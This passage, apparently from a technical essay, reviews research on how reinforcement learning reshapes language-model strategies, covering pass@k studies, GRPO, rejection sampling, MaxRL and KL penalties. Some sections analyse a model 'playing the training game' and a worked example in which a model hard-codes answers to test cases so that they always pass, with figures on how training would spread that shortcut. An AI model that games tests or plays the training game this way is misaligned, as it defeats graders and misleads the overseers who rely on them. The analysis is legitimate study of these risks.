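Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model better at sampling correct solutions it could already write, but did not give it new ones. They also compared the perplexity of responses to two AIME problems. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own more typical responses.

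This part of the evidence is weaker because it rests on only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a single rare decision. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent. The text could therefore look ordinary even if the solution depended on a decision the base model would almost never have made.

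Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to exploration. Programs that learned Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning often started from scratch and kept improving, but a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs. Pretraining makes the search feasible by giving the policy sensible outputs to try, but it also confines the search, because most outputs far from the pretrained habits are nonsense and get no reward. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested, so the network can apparently learn from examples what it might not have found through its own attempts.

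Even if the conclusion is right, it is only limited reassurance about the takeover arguments. If a base model plays the training game in even one rollout in ten thousand, training only has to make that existing strategy more common.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, including a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. A base model given hundreds of attempts might therefore appear to solve problems when it has only guessed the answers.

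Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They read every response that reached the right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved, those with success rates below 5 per cent. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four out of six. They also removed AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any working, and the base model still overtook the trained model on the remaining 18. These checks were careful, but they covered a small number of problems.

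Wen and colleagues checked on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they had another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, judge each one several times, and they checked some of the verdicts on difficult problems by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by an open recipe called DAPO, two models that Yue and colleagues had also compared.

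The base model again caught up by ordinary pass@k, but by CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed well ahead on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. The trained model gained little on MATH-500 and AMC23 because the base model could already solve most of those problems within a few tries. It gained nothing on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between its questions, many of which are physics questions with free-form answers, and DAPO's training problems, which are mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

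The judging model also introduces some uncertainty. Wen and colleagues count a chain of thought as correct only if it is both accurate and complete, so a base model that reaches the answer by a valid but abbreviated route may fail, while a trained model that writes out every step passes. The AIME gap remained when they tried strict and lenient rules for combining the judge's verdicts, but changing those rules would not remove a bias that affected every verdict in the same direction.

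Plain pass@k is the better guide to what an outcome grader could reinforce in the base model, because the grader also rewards lucky answers. CoT-Pass@K is better evidence about whether training makes sound methods available that were practically absent before. Training seems to have done this on the AIME problems, at least in the sense that the trained model solved some problems for which the base model produced no sound solution in about a thousand attempts. This result is what we would expect if training had raised the probability of those solutions in stages, and it does not show that their probability was zero at the start.

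Lucky answers can't account for the programming results, because hardly any program passes a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that the base models caught up on programming too, but Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron's developers, who reported that their model kept its lead over its base model on recent programming problems.

### How variety shrinks

Yue and colleagues also followed a single model during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition-level mathematics questions, with eight rollouts each time a question came up. If each step used one full batch, every question received about 230 attempts over 450 steps, far more than in R1-Zero's training.

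On the training questions, accuracy with one attempt rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On 821 similar questions that the model had not seen, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent, a loss of about 43 questions. The decline was gradual. But on MATH-500, an easier set, pass@256 was slightly above the base model's early in training for all six algorithms that the researchers compared. It later fell below the base model's for the one algorithm that they followed for longer.

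Sampling 32 rollouts per question instead of eight improved pass@128 a little, but the base model still scored higher. The researchers could run only 220 steps at that setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of what many more rollouts would do over a long run. They also raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems at large k, so its lower randomness explains at most part of the gap.

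Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared training with repeated sampling from the base model, which was not updated. They gave both the same number of attempts and counted how many training questions each solved at least once. Sampling from a fixed model and keeping the correct attempts is a very simple form of selection. The policy in training solved new questions faster at first, but it later slowed down and ended with fewer solved than the base model.

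This result is surprising at first, because every attempt at a question the policy has never solved earns zero, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. If the policy's behaviour on each question were independent of the rest, its attempts at unsolved questions would stay as varied as the base model's, and it could never fall behind. But Song and colleagues found that as the policy concentrated on the answers that worked for solved questions, it also produced fewer different answers to the unsolved ones, where variety was most needed.

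They measured variety by counting different final answers. Even in large samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 per question on average, so thousands of rollouts can contain only a few dozen different answers. But counting answers is a rough way of counting strategies, because quite different methods often reach the same answer, and one method can give several answers because of arithmetic mistakes.

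Comparisons at a fixed number of attempts, like this one, put training at a disadvantage in one respect. The base model can do well on questions where it already has a small chance of success. But because it is fixed, it doesn't benefit from the gradual process in which one successful habit makes another more likely, so no amount of sampling from it would reveal a strategy that only that process can reach.

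### Keeping rare choices alive

If training loses variety, designers can reward it. Song and colleagues added an exploration bonus, an extra reward for final answers that the policy has rarely given to a question. An answer that has appeared N times earns a bonus proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus falls to half by the fourth appearance and to a tenth by the hundredth. Because a policy could earn this bonus by attaching novel answers to any reasoning at all, the researchers let the bonus change only the reasoning.

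The simplest version of the bonus helped the policy solve more of its training questions but did not reliably improve its results on new ones. The researchers suspected that the bonus kept leading the policy back to wrong answers. A second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of one half, the bonus is positive for answers that have appeared fewer than four times and negative for those that have appeared more often. A third version penalises repetition among rollouts in the same batch. In tests with up to 32 attempts per problem, the second and third versions both beat ordinary training on nearly every measure, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

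A line of reasoning often changes direction at a word such as "wait", "however" or "perhaps". Base models sometimes choose one of these words where it is improbable, and so try a line of reasoning they would otherwise have missed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that ordinary training gradually eliminates these improbable choices.

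DeepSeek observed a sudden increase in "wait" during R1-Zero's training, which seems to contradict this. The two findings can both be true, because Huang and colleagues found that the words remained but came to appear mostly where the policy gave them a high probability. A model can stop to reconsider as a matter of routine while making fewer unexpected changes of direction.

A general reward for randomness raised the probability of irrelevant words along with useful ones, and performance collapsed sooner than in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues instead protected only improbable words that still had at least 2 per cent of the probability of the most likely word at that point, and only in rollouts that had scored below average. With this protection, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, using about 81,000 hours of processor time. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged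 60.17 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points higher than with the best earlier method.

Each technique widens exploration only to a limited extent. The word-level protection preserves options that already have a non-negligible probability under the policy at that moment, but doesn't help rarer ones. The bonus for new answers can push the policy somewhat further, but it works because a mathematics question has few plausible answers to count. An open-ended task, such as running a company or writing a research paper, has no such short list of answers.

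### Longer runs and larger models

The experiments that found no new solutions may have stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 project in prolonged reinforcement learning, tested this idea. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments may have kept to a single subject, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin. AceReason-Nemotron reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k as high as 1,024. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether a model would eventually outperform its base model with much larger training runs.

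Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, because most researchers can't afford long runs on larger ones. R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion, and greater size could either widen or narrow exploration. A larger base model probably starts with more strategies that are likely enough to be sampled, so training can reinforce more of them. But it also solves more problems from the start, and if concentrating on solved questions reduces variety on other questions, its range of strategies might narrow sooner.

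When a leading AI system solves an open mathematics problem, it produces something nobody had written down before, but the result alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The system also has a stronger base model, and it often spends a great deal of computation on the problem, sometimes making many attempts in parallel. To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the base model and the trained model the same problem, tools, and number of attempts, and then count how often each found a valid proof.

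## How a reward changes the model

How fast a rewarded strategy spreads depends on how the algorithm weighs successes against failures and how often the policy already used the strategy. The process closely resembles natural selection under some weighting rules, but under others a rare strategy with a large advantage can stay rare for almost the whole training run.

### One update

Most of the algorithms descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. For a question x, that direction is the average, over the policy's rollouts y, of

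(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the rollout's reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the rollout. The last factor, the gradient of the log probability, is the direction in weight space that increases the rollout's probability fastest. The update moves the weights in this direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if the reward is below it.

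Subtracting a baseline, the same number for every reward, doesn't change the average direction of the update. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can't make all its rollouts more likely at once, and the gradients of log probability average to zero over all possible rollouts. The baseline does make a gradient estimate from a small sample less noisy.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares each rollout with the others that answer the same question:

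weight = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example of the primes below 20, twelve of the sixteen rollouts got the right sum. The average reward was 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 0.58 and each failure a weight of −1.73.

Suppose instead that the policy makes 64 attempts at a hard problem and only one succeeds. That success gets a weight of √63, about 7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13, so the one success weighs as much as the 63 failures together. If it had failed too, every reward would equal the average, every weight would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all 64 attempts fail in about 94 per cent of groups. The policy also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeds.

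Dividing by the standard deviation makes hard problems count for more. Without the division, the total weight on this problem's successes would be about a sixteenth of the total for a problem that the policy solves half the time. With the division, it is about a quarter.

### When an update amounts to selection

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives how training changes a policy that is just a table of options. Each option i has an adjustable score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities p_i. Option i earns an average reward r_i, and r̄ is the policy's average reward.

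The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes the scores. Under it, each option follows

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection. The probability of an option with an above-average reward grows at a percentage rate proportional to its advantage, however rare the option is, and the option with the highest reward eventually takes over. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already connected the natural policy gradient with this equation. For a table trained this way, the assumption that training selects the highest-reward option is correct, as long as every option starts with some probability.

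Under the ordinary gradient, the score of option i changes at the rate p_i (r_i − r̄). The factor p_i appears because the policy seldom samples a rare option, which therefore seldom gets any credit. Take a table with two options, where the better one has probability p and earns Δ more than its rival. The two rules give

natural gradient: dp/dt = Δ p(1 − p)

ordinary gradient: dp/dt = 2Δ p²(1 − p)²

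The better option takes about 6.9/Δ units of time to grow from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent under the natural gradient, and about 506/Δ under the ordinary gradient. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and Δ equal to 1, this growth takes about 690 and 50,600 updates respectively.

A developer could choose a different learning rate for each method, so the ratio between these figures matters less than how much each one grows when the option starts out rarer. If the option starts at one in a million, the natural gradient takes about 13.8/Δ, twice as long as before, while the ordinary gradient takes about 500,000/Δ, roughly a thousand times as long. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, a one-in-a-million strategy would appear about five times. In a two-option table with a learning rate of 0.01, those appearances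 would make it at most about 10 per cent more probable.

The ordinary gradient also favours whatever is already common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two options both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Suppose a policy solves a problem by one correct method 6 per cent of the time and by another 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. By the time failures have fallen to about 3 per cent, the policy uses the first method 92 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. The replicator equation would have kept the ratio at two to one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates GRPO with three correct options and finds the same tendency. The policy stays accurate, but by about the 300th step nearly all the probability is on one option. If honesty and playing the training game earned equal reward, as in Cotra's tie, a tabular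 policy would shift towards whichever it used more at the start.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) treat recurring ways of reasoning as options in a table and liken GRPO to natural selection. The comparison is loose for rare options, because in their equation for GRPO, learning still slows down when an option is rare, though less than it does under the ordinary gradient.

The researchers use the model to study graders that make random mistakes. The outcome depends on the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, right answers eventually take over, and the mistakes only slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, learning reversed at the predicted point. Unlike a random mistake, a trick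 that reliably fools the tests earns full reward every time, so in a table it would outgrow honest attempts that sometimes fail.

### Training only on successes

Rejection sampling is the simplest form of selection among outputs. The policy generates several answers to each question, the grader discards the wrong ones, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The updated policy then generates the next set of answers.

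If the fine-tuned policy reproduced the successful answers in exactly the proportions in which they occurred, each round would be one generation of natural selection. An option's new probability would be its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. Suppose a strategy starts at 0.1 per cent of rollouts and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the usual approach succeeds 45 per cent of the time. The odds of the better strategy would double each round, and after ten rounds it would account for about half of all rollouts. Real rejection sampling only approximates this because the developer trains on a limited number of answers and takes a limited number of gradient steps from the current weights.

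*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared rejection sampling with GRPO on mathematics problems, using four answers per question. It tested a plain version of rejection sampling, RAFT, and an improved one, RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the policy since it wrote the answers and limits how far one batch can shift a token's probability. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on three benchmarks.

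| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieved about 99 per cent of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 95 per cent on the Llama model, without learning from failures. On the Qwen model it improved faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ policy, a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are, had fallen steeply. Xiong and colleagues conclude that learning from failures helps preserve exploration. This makes sense, because making a common wrong answer less likely leaves more probability for other outputs.

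"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning" attributes most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to ignoring problems on which every attempt failed. The paper's version of REINFORCE gave each failure a reward of −1 and used no baseline, so on those problems it made every sampled answer less likely, with no success to reinforce. Removing those problems produced the largest improvement. But this explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives those problems zero weight, and a variant with only that change earned no more reward than the original REINFORCE.

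### Which function of the success rate each method climbs

These algorithms have different formulas but similar objectives. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that when rewards are either 0 or 1, each algorithm raises some increasing function of t, the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. REINFORCE raises t itself. Rejection sampling raises approximately log t if it averages over the successes for each question. RAFT instead adds up the successes from all questions, which brings it closer to REINFORCE. GRPO raises approximately 2 arcsin √t.

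The slope of the function determines how much weight a question gets. If t is the model's success rate on the question, the slope is 1 for REINFORCE, 1/t for rejection sampling and 1/√(t(1 − t)) for GRPO. Relative to REINFORCE, GRPO gives a question with a 0.1 per cent success rate about 16 times as much weight as one with a 50 per cent success rate, and rejection sampling gives it 500 times as much.

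The effect on a rare success is large. The table below applies each function to the earlier two-option case, using the ordinary gradient and rewards of 1 and 0, so Δ is 1.

| Method | Function raised | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Time from one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 506 | 500,000 |
| GRPO | about 2 arcsin √t | 32 | 1,000 |
| Rejection sampling | about log t | 4 | 7 |

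Rarity therefore affects rejection sampling much as it affects the replicator equation. An option that is a thousand times rarer takes only about twice as long to become common.

These times assume unlimited rollouts for each update. With sixteen, a question with a success rate of 0.1 per cent usually produces no success to give extra weight to. Averaged over many groups of sixteen, GRPO multiplies the gradient for such a question by about 4 instead of 32, and rejection sampling multiplies it by about 16 instead of 1,000. A developer who wants rare successes to spread as they would under natural selection needs enough rollouts to find them regularly.

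Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. For a single question, a change that raises one of them raises them all, and a policy that is flexible enough maximises them all by putting all its probability on correct answers. The choice of function matters in practice because the model uses the same weights for many questions and the training run is limited in length.

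None of the functions favours one accepted answer over another, regardless of how the policy reached them. For a single question in a table, changing the function alters the speed of training but not its path, so the two correct methods that started at 6 and 3 per cent would still end at 92 and 5 per cent.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the logarithm is the right choice. Ordinary supervised learning maximises the log probability of the correct answer, and in their view reinforcement learning uses the plain success rate only because nobody can calculate the logarithm's gradient directly when the answer depends on random sampling. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

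log t = −[(1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 + (1 − t)³/3 + …]

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, while MaxRL keeps as many terms as there are rollouts per question. Extra rollouts make the estimate less noisy in both algorithms, but in MaxRL they also bring the function it maximizes closer to the logarithm.

MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. When one of 64 attempts succeeds, MaxRL gives the success a weight of 63 and each failure −1, compared with 7.9 and −0.13 under GRPO. If all 64 fail, neither method gets any training signal from them.

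Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a set of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts. They rewarded a network for naming the right category. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training when given enough guesses. Both reinforcement learning methods got the same kind of feedback from the same rare successes, so the difference came from the weighting.

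In a maze task with a million different training mazes, MaxRL with four rollouts per maze beat RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, with 128 rollouts per maze. When a small language model trained on the same school word problems for up to 50 passes, MaxRL improved it more slowly than GRPO at first, then overtook GRPO after about 30 passes.

The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO reduced pass@k at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. MaxRL improved on both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight comparisons. With a perfect checker picking out the right answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to solve as many problems as the GRPO-trained models.

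These results suggest that some of the narrowing in earlier experiments came from the choice of algorithm rather than from outcome-based training itself. The evidence covers only small models and rewards of 0 or 1, and the researchers were testing their own method. MaxRL also treats all successes on a question alike, so a rollout that uses a rare correct method gets no more credit than one that uses a common method.

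### From a table to a network

A neural network isn't a table, because the same weights produce all of its answers. An update that makes one rollout more likely also changes the probability of others, including rollouts for different questions. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, express this with the gradients of log probability. To a first approximation, an update on rollout A changes the log probability of rollout B by

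learning rate × weight of A × overlap between the two gradients

The overlap is positive if the changes that favour A also favour B, and negative if they work against B. The researchers measured this overlap between correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to competition problems, after another model had sorted the solutions by method. The overlap was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative.

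The times calculated for a table can therefore be too long or too short. A method that is rare on one question may become common there because it often succeeds on others. It may also decline because a competing method is rewarded on other questions, even if the policy hasn't tried the original question again. The change also depends on the optimiser. Xiong and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, so it follows neither the ordinary nor the natural gradient exactly.

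Huang and colleagues also argue that GRPO and similar algorithms concentrate the model's probability for each question on a single strategy, under assumptions about the learning rate, the length of rollouts and the limits on each update. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes. They attribute the drop to this loss of alternatives. Long runs don't always end in such a drop, since R1-Zero became far more accurate over 10,400 updates. Concentration on one strategy doesn't imply that the strategy was the best available.

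Barzdukas and colleagues tested selection directly by training several policies into one small language model and then applying reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the model initially answered as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the training had not included that label and the questions were otherwise the same. In a harder test with twenty policies that each answered questions with three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one policy that answered all three.

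In another experiment, reinforcement learning favoured the more common of two policies that earned the same reward. The model contained three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Of the training examples, 80 per cent showed the 2024 policy, 15 per cent the 2025 policy and 5 per cent the 2026 policy. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The 2025 policy's share rose to 81 per cent. The 2026 policy became dominant, with a 96 per cent share, only after further training on questions labelled 2026, which no other policy answered.

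In these experiments a real network behaved much like a table under selection, but the researchers had made selection easy. They had put every candidate into the model beforehand, and even the rarest winner accounted for about 5 per cent of the examples. A strategy that starts at one in a million would be a much harder test.

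## How far training moves the model from its start

A strategy that earns more reward than its rivals can still take over only if training carries the policy far enough from the base model. Researchers usually measure this distance by KL divergence. They sample many outputs y from the trained policy π and average

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀ is the policy at the start. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If everything the policy now writes has become twice as probable as it was before training, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

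### The KL penalty

Training with a penalty for drift, like InstructGPT's, maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

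β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so the result also holds when one attempt consists of many actions.

With β at 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of each correct output is multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, relative to each wrong one. Outputs with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the base model. In the earlier example, two correct methods started at 6 and 3 per cent. The penalised optimum keeps their ratio at two to one, whereas the ordinary gradient without a penalty took them to 92 and 5 per cent.

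Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, even if the base model hardly ever produced them. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with the penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies this interpretation to AI alignment and points out that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

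A weak penalty barely limits how far the optimal policy can move from the starting model. At β = 0.02, the factor exp(1/β) is about 5 × 10²¹, so a strategy with a base probability of one in a trillion would become far more likely than all the strategies that earn no reward combined. However, the formula describes only the optimum, and a real run would never reach it without first sampling the strategy.

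### Best-of-N as a yardstick

In best-of-N sampling, a program generates N outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is selection among outputs in its plainest form, and its divergence from the original model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Maximum divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the grader rewards one of them. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, because more samples change nothing once the model always gives the rewarded output. Similarly, if a model answers a question correctly with probability t and the grader only distinguishes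 right from wrong, the divergence levels off at −ln t, which is 0.5 nats for a success rate of 60 per cent and 4.6 nats for 1 per cent.

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable as it was. Even with a million samples per question, a strategy with an original probability of one in a trillion would appear in at most one answer in a million.

### Divergence in practice

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early RLHF paper from the AI company Anthropic, the penalty coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points between two responses corresponds to a predicted 52.5 per cent chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers thought such a small penalty might be "wholly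 unnecessary".

Best-of-N would need about 10⁴⁴ samples per question to reach a divergence of 100 nats. Much of the model's movement under RLHF may have had little to do with reward, so the divergence doesn't show that RLHF selected that hard. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a shift of 0.1 nats per token, perhaps only a change of tone, comes to 50 nats over 500 tokens.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models with each method and scored the results with the large model. As the policy moved further from its start, its score from the large model first rose and then fell, because the policy was exploiting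 errors in the smaller models.

For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its start than best-of-N did, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-N always samples from the original model, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different methods, but it predicts results well within one method. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a newer law relating reward to divergence, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters. The law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

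Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of experiments. When they varied it, the large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages updates that move the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near its starting point.

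The use of a KL penalty varies in outcome-based training too. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) surveys released models and reports that DeepSeek used a KL penalty for R1-Zero, while PRIME, an open recipe that adds token-level feedback to outcome rewards, does not use one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines why a KL penalty also gives little protection against rare outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose an output with a base probability of one in a billion exploits an error in a reward model and receives 1,000 points. A policy that produces it 1 per cent of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats. A grader with a maximum reward of 1 point rules out this kind of failure, since the same change would then raise the average by at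 most 0.01.

### A shortcut that always passes

Suppose a model tries to solve programming tasks honestly 99.9 per cent of the time and passes the tests on 60 per cent of those attempts. In the other 0.1 per cent, it uses a shortcut, such as writing special code for the test cases, and always passes. The grader awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The formula for the penalised optimum gives the shortcut's eventual share of attempts, but that share depends on what happens to the honest failures.

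In the first case, training can pick out the successful honest outputs. These make up 59.94 per cent of the base model's attempts (0.999 × 0.6), and the shortcut makes up 0.1 per cent. Both earn a reward of 1, so the ratio between them stays the same as the failures disappear. The shortcut's share rises to 0.1/60.04, or about 0.17 per cent, and lowering β can't raise it further.

In the second case, training can change how often the model uses each strategy but not how often honest work passes. Honest work gets an average reward of 0.6, and the shortcut gets 1. The odds of the shortcut rise by a factor of exp(0.4/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.1 and 3,000 at β = 0.05.

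| What happens to honest work | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training picks out the successes | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Success rises to 95% and no further | 0.2% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Success stays at 60% | 5% | 75% | almost 100% |
| Always passes on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 38% | 40% | 40% |

Filtering outputs is therefore different from choosing among strategies. A filter discards honest attempts that fail, and the grader scores the remaining honest attempts as highly as the shortcut. Choosing between an honest model and a shortcut-taking model would mean comparing their average scores, 0.6 and 1, so the shortcut-taking model would win. Cotra's argument about honesty and the training game also compares averages.

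Real training can resemble either case, depending on why honest attempts fail. If the model sometimes picks a poor method or forgets an edge case, it can learn to avoid these mistakes, and honest attempts come to earn as much reward as the shortcut. If the tests are unreliable or the task is too hard for the model, practice won't help, and the shortcut keeps earning more.

The last row of the table shows that the average success rate can be misleading. Honest work again passes 60 per cent of the time overall, but it never passes on two tasks in five, so on those tasks a filter can keep only the shortcut. The calculation assumes that the model can tell the two kinds of task apart. If it can't, and treats all tasks alike, the third row applies instead.

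Developers can therefore make the shortcut less attractive without improving the grader, by removing tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly. Adding harder tasks before the model is ready can have the opposite effect.

### The nearest of many solutions

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how far reinforcement learning moves a model without a KL penalty to hold it near its start. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared GRPO, using rewards of 1 and 0, to supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and also tested them on unrelated tasks.

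When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model less and damaged its other abilities less. The divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. A simple curve relating the two explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment, which the researchers could run to completion.

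In the small experiment, a network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, for example, so there were many perfect policies. Reinforcement learning tended towards one close to the original network. Supervised training moved the network to whichever policy the labels specified, which could be much further away. But the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when the researchers calculated which labels would require the least movement and trained it on those, so reinforcement learning had not found the closest solution.

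Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect to the model learning from its own outputs, which it already gives a reasonable probability. Training only on the model's own successes had much the same effect as GRPO, so learning from failures was not the reason.

They also prove, for rewards of 1 and 0 and under certain conditions, that policy-gradient training converges on whichever perfect policy diverges least from the starting one. Their proof treats each round as filtering out the failures and then fitting the policy to what remains. Small steps of the ordinary gradient can lead to a different policy. With the two correct methods, the policy that ended at 92 and 5 per cent had moved about 2.4 nats. A policy with the same accuracy and the original two-to-one ratio would have moved about 2.2. So a method that used to supply a third of the successes can nearly disappear from them with only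 0.2 nats of extra movement.

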